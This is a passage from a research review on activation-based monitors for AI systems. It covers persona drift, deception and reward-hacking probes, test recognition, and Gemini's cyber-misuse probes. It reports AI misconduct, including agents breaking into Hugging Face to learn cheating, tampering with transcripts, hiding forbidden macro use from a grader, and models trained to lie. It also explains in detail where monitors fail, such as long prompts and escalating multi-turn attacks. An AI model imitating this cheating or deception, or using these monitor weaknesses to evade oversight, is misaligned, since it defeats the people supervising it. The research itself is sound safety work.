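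The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest message, though the word "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. The content of that message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position in the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a jailbreak led Qwen 3 32B to act as a dealer in insider information, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant end of the axis.

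Lu and colleagues measured how position on the axis relates to harmful behaviour by giving the models a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further a model was from the assistant end in its first reply, the more often it answered harmful requests. The correlation was 0.39–0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation. The role also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful replies. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful replies, so a normal reading is more informative than an unusual one. An alarm for unusual readings would flag a lot of harmless role-play.

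The researchers also used the axis to intervene, with a method they call activation capping. If $u$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, capping replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h + \max(\tau - h \cdot u,\, 0)\,u$$

With $\tau = 5$, an activation at position 2 is raised to 5, while one at position 6 is unchanged. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that a quarter of the positions in their role-playing data fell below it, and capped activations in 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama-3.3-70B. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose these settings using results from the same evaluations, so the figure may somewhat overstate the effect.

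Capping can also change the activations a monitor receives. In Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers capped layers 56 to 71. The high-stakes probe that McKenzie and colleagues built for the same model uses layer 31, which comes before the capped layers, so capping wouldn't alter its activations for a given text. A probe on a capped layer or a later one would receive altered activations, and its builder would need to recheck its threshold.

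### Drift in long coding sessions

In Lu and colleagues' short conversations, coding kept models close to the assistant character, but real coding sessions can run for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, first released in May 2026, Ding, Yu and colleagues studied 57 real sessions that developers had donated. At various points in each session, they copied the conversation so far, told the model to set the coding task aside, and asked it a question such as which programming language it prefers. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

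A model may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but choose Python after a long session. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the usual assistant manner. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure, to separate the effect of the session from that of length alone.

After one real session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. In tests added in September 2026, the drop was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

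The size of the measured effect also depends on which judge scores the answers. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points according to the main judge, but other judges disagreed even about whether they had fallen or risen. Simple counts of features such as hedging phrases, which don't depend on a judge, also shifted in the most closely studied session.

The change usually appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, as coding tools do when a session gets too long, didn't reliably undo it. Text from an unrelated session produced a similar change, so the change seems to come from real coding work in general rather than the history of a particular session.

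For activation monitors, the main limitation is that Ding and colleagues measured the models' replies. Steering along the one direction they tested didn't restore the models' usual manner, so the change in wording may not correspond to movement along the Assistant Axis. A model saying that it likes Python is also very different from misconduct. The study gives a reason to test monitors on long sessions, but it doesn't show that monitor scores change during them.

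### Can mood or persona set off a misuse alarm?

A monitor for misuse should give the same request the same score whether the user is cheerful or miserable, unless the mood says something about the risk. Suppose a request has activation $x$ in a neutral conversation and $x'$ in a distressed one. If $e$ is an emotion or persona direction of length 1, the difference between the activations consists of a movement of size $a$ along $e$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it. For a probe with weights $w$, the change in the score is then

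$$w \cdot (x' - x) = a\,(w \cdot e) + w \cdot r$$

The first term can cause errors only if the conversation moves the activation along $e$ and the probe gives weight to that direction. If $a = 10$ and $w \cdot e = 0.13$, the score rises by 1.3, so a harmless request that would have scored 4 scores 5.3 and exceeds a threshold of 5. If $w \cdot e$ were −0.13, a harmful request that would have scored 6 would score 4.7 and go undetected. Distress could therefore cause false alarms with one probe and missed detections with another.

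No known published study keeps a request fixed, varies the user's tone or the model's persona, and reports a misuse monitor's scores. There is indirect evidence that tone or persona could affect those scores. The results on emotion vectors and the Assistant Axis show that conversations move activations along emotion and persona directions, and there is some evidence that directions for misconduct overlap with these. In Mythos Preview, the ten emotion vectors most similar to a feature for "unsafe and risky code" all represented intense negative emotions. The closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. This overlap is small, but random directions in a model with 8,192 numbers per activation would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. A probe for dangerous code might overlap with emotion vectors to a similar degree.

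Persona directions can detect misconduct without further training. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The difference between the average activations for the two groups helped separate deceptive from honest replies in five other datasets. This overlap between playing a deceptive character and deceiving may be useful for a deception monitor, but it could cause a misuse monitor to give higher scores to every request a user makes after asking for a shady character in a play.

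The closest evidence from a monitor comes from McKenzie and colleagues, whose high-stakes probe gave false alarms on some social media posts about depression. The posts often combined alarming phrases with polite or hopeful language, so the emotion, the wording or the subject could explain the errors. The probe also flagged very short messages with no emotional content, including "What's the schedule?"

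Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested truth probes on the open model Gemma 3 27B by replaying scripted conversations, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, the probe's scores reversed, so that false answers scored higher than true ones. On general science questions, the scores hardly changed. A science fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model took part. If misuse probes behave the same way, a dark story may change their scores less than a role-play does, and a request unrelated to the role-play may get its usual score.

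A probe's direction can also remain useful after a model's persona changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained models to adopt personas and then fitted a new truth probe to each one. The 30 new probes pointed in largely the same direction as the original. If this also holds for misuse probes, the operator of a model with a new persona may only need to adjust the probe's threshold.

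### Testing the effect with a fixed request

A direct test would take a set of harmless and harmful requests and place each one, with its wording unchanged, after several different passages.

| Text before the request | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Neutral account of the user's day | starting point for comparison |
| Anguished account of a bereavement | distress |
| The same bereavement in flat, factual language | subject without the emotional tone |
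| Violent scene from a novel | dark fiction |
| Instruction to speak as a cheerful pirate | harmless persona |
| Real coding session | long session |
| Meaningless text of the same length as the session | length alone |

A similar design has already worked for models' own displays of distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that these displays became more frequent as users kept rejecting a model's answers. When neutral messages such as "Continue" replaced the rejections and the format stayed the same, expressed frustration stayed flat, even on puzzles that had no solution.

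The emotional passage added to a request must not change how risky the request is. Someone who rages about a former partner and then asks for that person's address has given evidence of intent, so the score should rise. But mentioning a bereavement shouldn't affect the score of a request to scan a network for faulty software. Researchers could have people rate each request with and without the passage, then drop any request whose rating changes. For a high-stakes probe, this would exclude many requests about medicines, because distress makes some of them more dangerous.

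Because emotion scores follow the current passage, the researcher should record the probe's scores on the request's tokens as well as the pooled score for the whole prompt. If only the pooled score rises, the monitor is probably responding to the distressed passage. If the scores on the request rise too, the earlier text has changed how the model represents the request. A long neutral passage may also dilute the pooled score of a harmful request.

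Score changes are also easier to measure than changes in the false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a hundred harmless requests produce about one false alarm, so a researcher could not distinguish a doubling of the rate from chance. With the same hundred requests, the researcher could detect a consistent rise in the score, then use a larger set to estimate the effect at the monitor's threshold. The researcher needs the harmful requests to find out whether any of the passages causes misses.

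A change in the score still wouldn't show that the emotion or persona direction $e$ caused it, so the last step is to steer along that direction. Adding $\alpha e$ to the activation at the layer used by a linear probe with weights $w$ changes each token's score by exactly $\alpha\,(w \cdot e)$, regardless of what the model computes, so it gives no information about that computation. A better test is to steer at an earlier layer, run the later layers on the changed activation, and compare the result with equally large pushes in random directions.

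The reverse intervention is more informative. The researcher keeps the distressed passage but, at an earlier layer, sets the activation's position along $e$ to its value in the neutral version. If the score returns to normal, the emotion direction accounts for the change. If it doesn't, the cause may be the wording of the passage, or the model may also represent distress along other directions.

If the direction accounts for the change, one remedy is to remove it from the probe by replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot e)\,e$. Movement along $e$ at the probe's layer then has no direct effect on the score, but the probe may lose useful information, as Fomin's did without the directions that identify datasets. Alternatively, adding distressed but harmless requests to the training data, along with harmful requests in the same tone, would let the probe learn how much weight to give the direction.

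## Deception, reward hacking and recognition of tests

Some monitors are meant to detect misconduct itself, such as deceiving people or cheating on a task, rather than emotion or persona, which are at best warning signs of it. To build one, researchers need examples in which they know what the model was doing, and most of these come from scenarios they staged themselves. Those scenarios usually contain an instruction to lie, a role to play or signs of a test, and a probe may learn to detect one of these instead of the misconduct.

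### Lying, role-play and being wrong

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers the broader category of lying, and counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whatever the purpose.

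| What the model does | Makes a false statement | Has the true answer | Tries to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a date wrong | yes | no | no |
| Gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice, after training to do so | yes | perhaps | probably not |
| Plays a flat-earther at the user's request | yes | yes | no |
| Explains how swindlers lie | no | yes | no |
| Denies deleting files so that the user won't check | yes | yes | yes |

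A model that misinforms someone may be carrying out a trained response, much as an opossum plays dead. Smith and colleagues suggest testing for this by varying the situation, including what the listener seems to believe, because a strategic deceiver should adapt. Without such tests, even elaborate behaviour is hard to classify. They describe a model that was trained to judge loan applications on data biased against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise applicants of those nationalities in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit of harsher wording.

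Role-play is harder to rule out, because researchers often use it to elicit examples of deception. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone.

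A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, then its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a good deception monitor should not flag it.

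### A probe built from instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions using the activations on each statement's tokens, excluding the last few. Because the statements were the same in both conditions, the probe couldn't use their wording. But the probe only had to detect the effect of the instruction in training, so it never had to distinguish a lie from a true statement.

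The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered detection on the role-playing test to 73.2%.

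The code had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the monitor judges whole replies. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring 1, and five harmless replies have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 25 of the 95,025 tokens score 3, so a threshold just above 1 is higher than more than 99% of the token scores but still flags 5% of the replies. A threshold that is too low makes the detection rate look better than it would be at a true 1% false-positive rate.

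### From prompted lies to trained ones

A model prompted to lie has that instruction in its context, where it affects every later activation. A model that learned to lie in training has no such instruction, so it is a harder test for a monitor. It is also harder to label, because a model trained to call the sky green might believe it or might have learned the phrase as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to misbehave and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said.

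They therefore trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One set, for example, treats every user as female. These models use feminine forms when asked for a French translation of a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

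| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions to deceive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | not given | 0.82 |

The language model had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The probe trained on instructions to deceive still scored at chance when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so it didn't transfer to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from the training.

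The instruction-based probe could still rank replies to some extent. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while its balanced accuracy fell almost to 0.5, so part of the problem was the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on replies to ordinary instructions, and it was evidently wrong for questions about a model's secrets.

Liars' Bench had already found that detectors performed near chance in many settings, including some with models trained to lie. In some of its settings, the model lies without being directly told to. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses three of these settings to test whether probes transfer. In one, the model denies knowing an answer after the user has expressed a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of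 its established description of itself.

The labels in the multiple-choice setting are questionable. Its questions come from a test of dangerous knowledge, and when Cooney and colleagues used a model to check that test, the model flagged about 30% of the questions as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer. A similar check contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels that Liars' Bench gives to replies from Llama-3.3-70B. In an earlier version of the setting, Smith and colleagues saw Gemma 3 27B choose a wrong answer and then immediately explain that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This is hardly deception, since the model admitted the sabotage to the user. Some of the detectors' apparent failures may therefore be errors in the labels.

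### Truth and obedience

If the probes don't detect lies, their training suggests what they might detect instead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work by having a model play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a true answer from the model as a normal assistant and a false answer from the model in character.

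In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character instead of the falsehood. The second test removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the character's prompt. In the third test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to score a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", as more truthful than a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]".

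The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data for the probe | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
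| "Are you a helpful AI?" (the sleeper-agent question) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Honest and lying replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the older probes reacted strongly to obedience. A true answer from a "flat-earther" breaks character, which may be why several probes scored it as the lie. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe in the table themselves. Its training data includes questions on which the model is told to give the wrong answer, so a probe that relied on obedience would do badly in training. Its perfect score in the third test is therefore unsurprising. Its result on the characters is better evidence because the training data didn't include them.

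On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two others, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Because both answers were obedient, a shortcut other than obedience must have misled the probe.

Even the best probe detects falsehood rather than deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when the user has asked it to play a character, because readers may be misled either way. By this definition, a monitor should flag a model whenever it convincingly plays a flat-earther. An operator who wants alarms only when a model is trying to mislead someone would count those flags as false positives.

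### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking is easier to define than deception because it depends less on what the model believes. A model reward hacks when it raises its score on a task without a matching rise in the quality the developer wants. For example, an agent that finds the answer key and copies it gets full marks, but its work has none of that quality.

Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. The behaviours counted included recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently. These behaviours differ greatly in seriousness, and the high rates may partly reflect a broad definition of reward hacking.

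In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. According to Goodfire, models involved in the incident also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such tampering could hide cheating from a monitor that relies on the transcript, but a monitor that reads activations as the model runs might catch it.

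Goodfire found its signal by taking the difference between average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. To check what the resulting direction represents, it looked for the internet passages that activate the direction most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about an image-processing model that hid information in its output for later use. Neither passage describes a programmer struggling with a task, so the direction doesn't seem to represent only difficult tasks or a style of code.

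But the passages describe cheating by someone else, so the direction evidently responds to the subject of gaming a measure, whether or not the model is doing it. An agent that reviews another agent's work for cheating, or writes an essay on the topic, might also trigger the monitor. To support its claim that models "know" they are cheating, Goodfire would need to show that the signal is higher when the model cheats than when it only discusses cheating.

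Goodfire reports that its probes catch cheating that language models miss when they read an agent's reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in this result. A separate paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), also found transfer, using directions from coding sessions to reduce cheating in tasks that don't involve code. It changed the activations only when the probe's score passed a threshold, similar to the capping method for the Assistant Axis. The reduction in cheating suggests that the directions affect the model's behaviour as well as predicting it.

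### Does the probe detect cheating or difficulty?

A model that can solve a task has little reason to cheat, so cheating and difficulty tend to occur together. A probe meant to detect cheating could therefore be responding to repeated failure, or to whatever makes the "desperate" score rise as a model's attempts fail. Testing the probe on honest attempts at impossible tasks and on cheating at easy ones can separate these explanations. A probe that responds to difficulty would score the honest attempts higher, while one that responds to cheating would score them lower.

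Which token a probe reads also matters, because a probe that reads activations after the model has written a cheat may only be detecting the cheat in the text. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids this by reading activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. It presents the same tasks and solutions to the model at different stages of training, and builds separate directions for whether a solution is correct, for whether it will earn the reward, and for reasoning about exploits. These directions should be more informative than a single cheating score, since a monitor could look for cases in which the model predicts that a wrong solution will earn the reward.

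In other studies, the source of the examples may reveal the label. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on reward-hacking examples and ordinary instructions in different proportions. The researchers trained their monitor only on models fine-tuned entirely on one kind or the other, then tested it on models fine-tuned on both. This does test transfer to new models, but fine-tuning on reward-hacking examples also changes a model's style and subject matter, so the monitor could detect signs of that fine-tuning in replies that contain no cheating.

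The labels often come from another language model. GPT-5.4 judged the training runs in *hacktrace* (2026), which detects reward hacking while a model writes code. A second model provided a comparison for earlier batches, and a person checked labels with a language model's help in reading the code. Like the high-stakes probe, whose labels came from GPT-4o, a probe trained this way may reproduce the judge's mistakes, such as overlooking subtle cheats. A test that uses the same judge won't reveal those mistakes.

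### Turning activations into text

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This can change how the model behaves and gives a probe something else to detect, though it isn't misconduct. Researchers can look for statements of suspicion in the model's reasoning, but the model may suspect a test without writing that down.

The method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which one copy of a model describes an activation and another reconstructs it from the description, can reveal such cases. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

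$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The trained systems reached 0.6–0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning.

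In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are short commands that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for recognition of tests by taking 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's replies in each transcript and having a language model check the 50 descriptions for any reference to a test. The figures below come from their paper and from Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

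| Type of transcript | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Tests of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

In the tests of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The 4% for internal coding sessions is two of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had detected testing as a topic, just as Goodfire's direction responds to passages about cheating.

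Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check whether the model truly believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards recognition of tests increased the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering away from it reduced the rate. They also had Claude make prompts from 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measured rate was equal or lower on the realistic versions of all 11 evaluations, although some differences were small enough to be chance.

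These results support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages themselves are not reliable. If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions has a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, about 5% of transcripts ($1 - 0.999^{50}$) will show a false sign of recognition. Sampling can also miss real signs. In the blackmail scenario, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the method detected them, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely came from the relevant passage.

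The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers trust themes that recur across tokens more than single claims. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which takes too much compute for screening live traffic. Linear probes need much less compute, and *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that they can identify activations associated with test recognition in open models.

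### Test recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now reports a related measure when it releases a model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for test recognition. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

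A score of 6 or more requires the recognition to influence a specific choice. Recognition that has no connection to what the model does scores between 2 and 5. The share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test could therefore be much higher than 43%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) complained that the card makes this share hard to work out and barely estimates how the recognition changes the model's behaviour.

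That change could go in either direction. A model might behave better in order to pass, which would make it look safer than it is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* raises the possibility that a model might also comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. The audit would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Staged examples as training data

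If models recognise staged scenes, probes can learn to do so too. Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether they would expect to see various system prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real software. The question itself may have raised suspicion, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most likely job of each prompt's author. It often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

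Suppose a builder collects deceptive replies from scenes like these and honest replies from ordinary conversations.

| | Staged scene | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reply | in the training data as "deceptive" | missing |
| Honest reply | missing | in the training data as "honest" |

A probe that detects staging would separate this training data perfectly. In use, it would miss deception in ordinary conversations, which is what the operator wants to catch, and flag honest replies in anything that resembles a test. Some of the instruction-based probe's corrected detection rate of 73.2% could likewise come from a difference in setting, because the deceptive replies came from role-playing scenes and the replies used to set the threshold came from everyday instructions. The plausibility results don't show that the probe relies on this difference, since a model can represent staging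 along directions to which the probe gives no weight.

Honest replies to the same staged prompts would fill one of the gaps. In the earlier comparison, the probe trained on honest and lying replies to the same prompt performed well when both answers followed the character's prompt. It still failed to separate truth from obedience, so pairing replies this way removes only one shortcut. A builder could also use the realism test from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewriting staged scenes to look like ordinary use while keeping the deception the same, and check whether the probe's scores fall.

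Deceptive replies from ordinary use are much harder to collect, because researchers would have to find them and establish what the model was trying to do. Examples of reward hacking are easier to collect, since models cheat on standard benchmarks without being prompted to. But a benchmark is itself a test, and Goodfire describes recognising the evaluation as a form of reward hacking. To show that a probe detects cheating rather than recognition of the test, its builder needs honest runs on the same benchmarks, including runs in which the model recognised the test and still solved the problem.

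## From training data to live traffic

A monitor that works on carefully built test data can still fail in deployment. Live prompts may be hundreds of times longer than the training examples, harm may emerge only over several messages, and a company may replace the model but keep the old probe. Kramár and colleagues measured the effects of long prompts and multi-turn conversations while developing the monitors for Gemini.

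### A cyber-misuse monitor for Gemini

The target was any prompt that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Such prompts resemble requests from defenders and look somewhat like ordinary programming questions, which are far more common. A monitor therefore has many chances to raise a false alarm.

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives. The hard negatives include requests to explain a historical break-in, check code for weaknesses as part of secure development, and help with exercises on security training sites. Many of the ordinary prompts came from real chat and coding traffic, with personal details removed.

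The multi-turn conversations are synthetic. In the attacks, a user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually becomes openly malicious. In the matching hard negatives, the user discusses security in a similar way but never becomes malicious. To make long prompts of up to about a million tokens, the researchers surrounded short requests with public code on related subjects.

| Data | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
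|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks and long harmless code | no | no | yes |

The training set had only 3,175 prompts, of which 41 were multi-turn attacks. Even the short ordinary prompts differed between stages. None of those used to choose the threshold involved code, but all of those in the test did, and the test prompts came from a different Google product than the training traffic.

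Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points, then kept the version and threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. With the weights described earlier (50, 5 and 2), one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as 10 extra points of missed attacks or 25 extra points of false alarms on hard negatives.

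The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes missed so many. For the probe they eventually selected, the change reduced the share of multi-turn attacks missed from 39% to 26%, but increased the share of long harmless code prompts flagged from 0.4% to 1.2%.

### Very long prompts

The table gives percentage error rates on the test data. The selected probe uses attention to average the scores within each stretch of ten tokens, then keeps the highest average. Except where noted, the probes were trained only on short prompts and short conversations.

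| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless code flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
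| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 13.4 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 20.9 | 13.1 |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed only 14% of short attacks, so its near-total failure on long ones comes from averaging, which dilutes the attack's signal across many tokens. Dilution also affects the attention probe, because it didn't learn from short prompts to ignore so much surrounding code. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, so the activations already contained the information needed to detect the attacks.

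The moving average and MultiMax have the opposite problem. They raise more false alarms on long prompts, because both keep peak scores and long prompts contain more peaks. The moving average flagged 1.0% of short ordinary prompts and 13.6% of long ones, while MultiMax flagged 0.3% and 7.8%.

The selected probe averages over short stretches, which reduces both kinds of error, but its false positive rate still rose from 0.7% on short ordinary prompts to 1.2% on long ones.

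These comparisons depend partly on the thresholds, which the researchers chose using short prompts. A higher threshold would reduce MultiMax's false alarms on long code but make it miss more attacks, and the table doesn't show how large each change would be. Results for probes that use the MultiMax rule also varied a lot between training runs.

Training on long prompts addresses the problem more directly, but it was 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The resulting attention probe had a weighted error of 2.4%, only slightly better than the selected probe's 2.6%. The selected pooling rule mainly compensates for the change in prompt length. On 12 other classification tasks, where training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe was among the best.

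### Conversations that turn malicious

Multi-turn attacks remain difficult for all the probes. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26% of multi-turn ones. The moving average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it evidently responded to the subject or its vocabulary.

Pooling may be part of the problem. A pooling rule based on one high-scoring passage suits a single blatant request, but the evidence in an escalating conversation may be spread over several mild messages. The probe could in principle still learn to detect the escalation, though 41 training examples are probably too few. Kramár and colleagues don't report whether more multi-turn data would help.

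The false positive rates on these conversations are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the selected probe's 11.5% and the attention probe's 3.3% differ by five conversations.

### What a language model adds

When used to monitor the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more multi-turn attacks than the selected probe but flagged twice as many short hard negatives. Long prompts caused problems for language models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest one tested, missed 55% of long attacks.

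Which monitor is better depends on how much a missed attack matters to the operator. With a weight of 5 for missed attacks, Flash had the lower weighted error, at 2.0% compared with 2.6% for the selected probe. With a weight of 1, the probe had the lower error, at 0.9% compared with 1.3% for Flash. The probe benefits because the researchers could adjust its threshold to the new weights, while Flash gave the same yes-or-no verdicts in both cases.

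A cascade of the selected probe and Flash did better than either monitor alone, while sending fewer than 10% of the prompts to Flash. (The paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.) Sending Flash more prompts than this made the results worse, because Flash reversed some of the probe's correct verdicts. The advantage is uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers compared the cascade's thresholds on the test data.

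The cascade doesn't remove the weakness on multi-turn attacks, because Flash misses 13.5% of them on its own and never receives the ones that the probe confidently scores low. Determined adversaries can still defeat both probes and language-model monitors.

### Training on text the model did not write

The Gemini monitors score prompts, which the monitored model does not write. Other monitors score the model's replies or reasoning, but builders often train them on text from another model. Researchers call such text off-policy and the monitored model's own output on-policy.

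Off-policy data can mislead a probe because it differs from the text the monitored model would write. Another model phrases things differently, makes different mistakes and may misbehave in ways the monitored model never would. A probe trained on that model's text could learn to detect features that don't appear in deployment.

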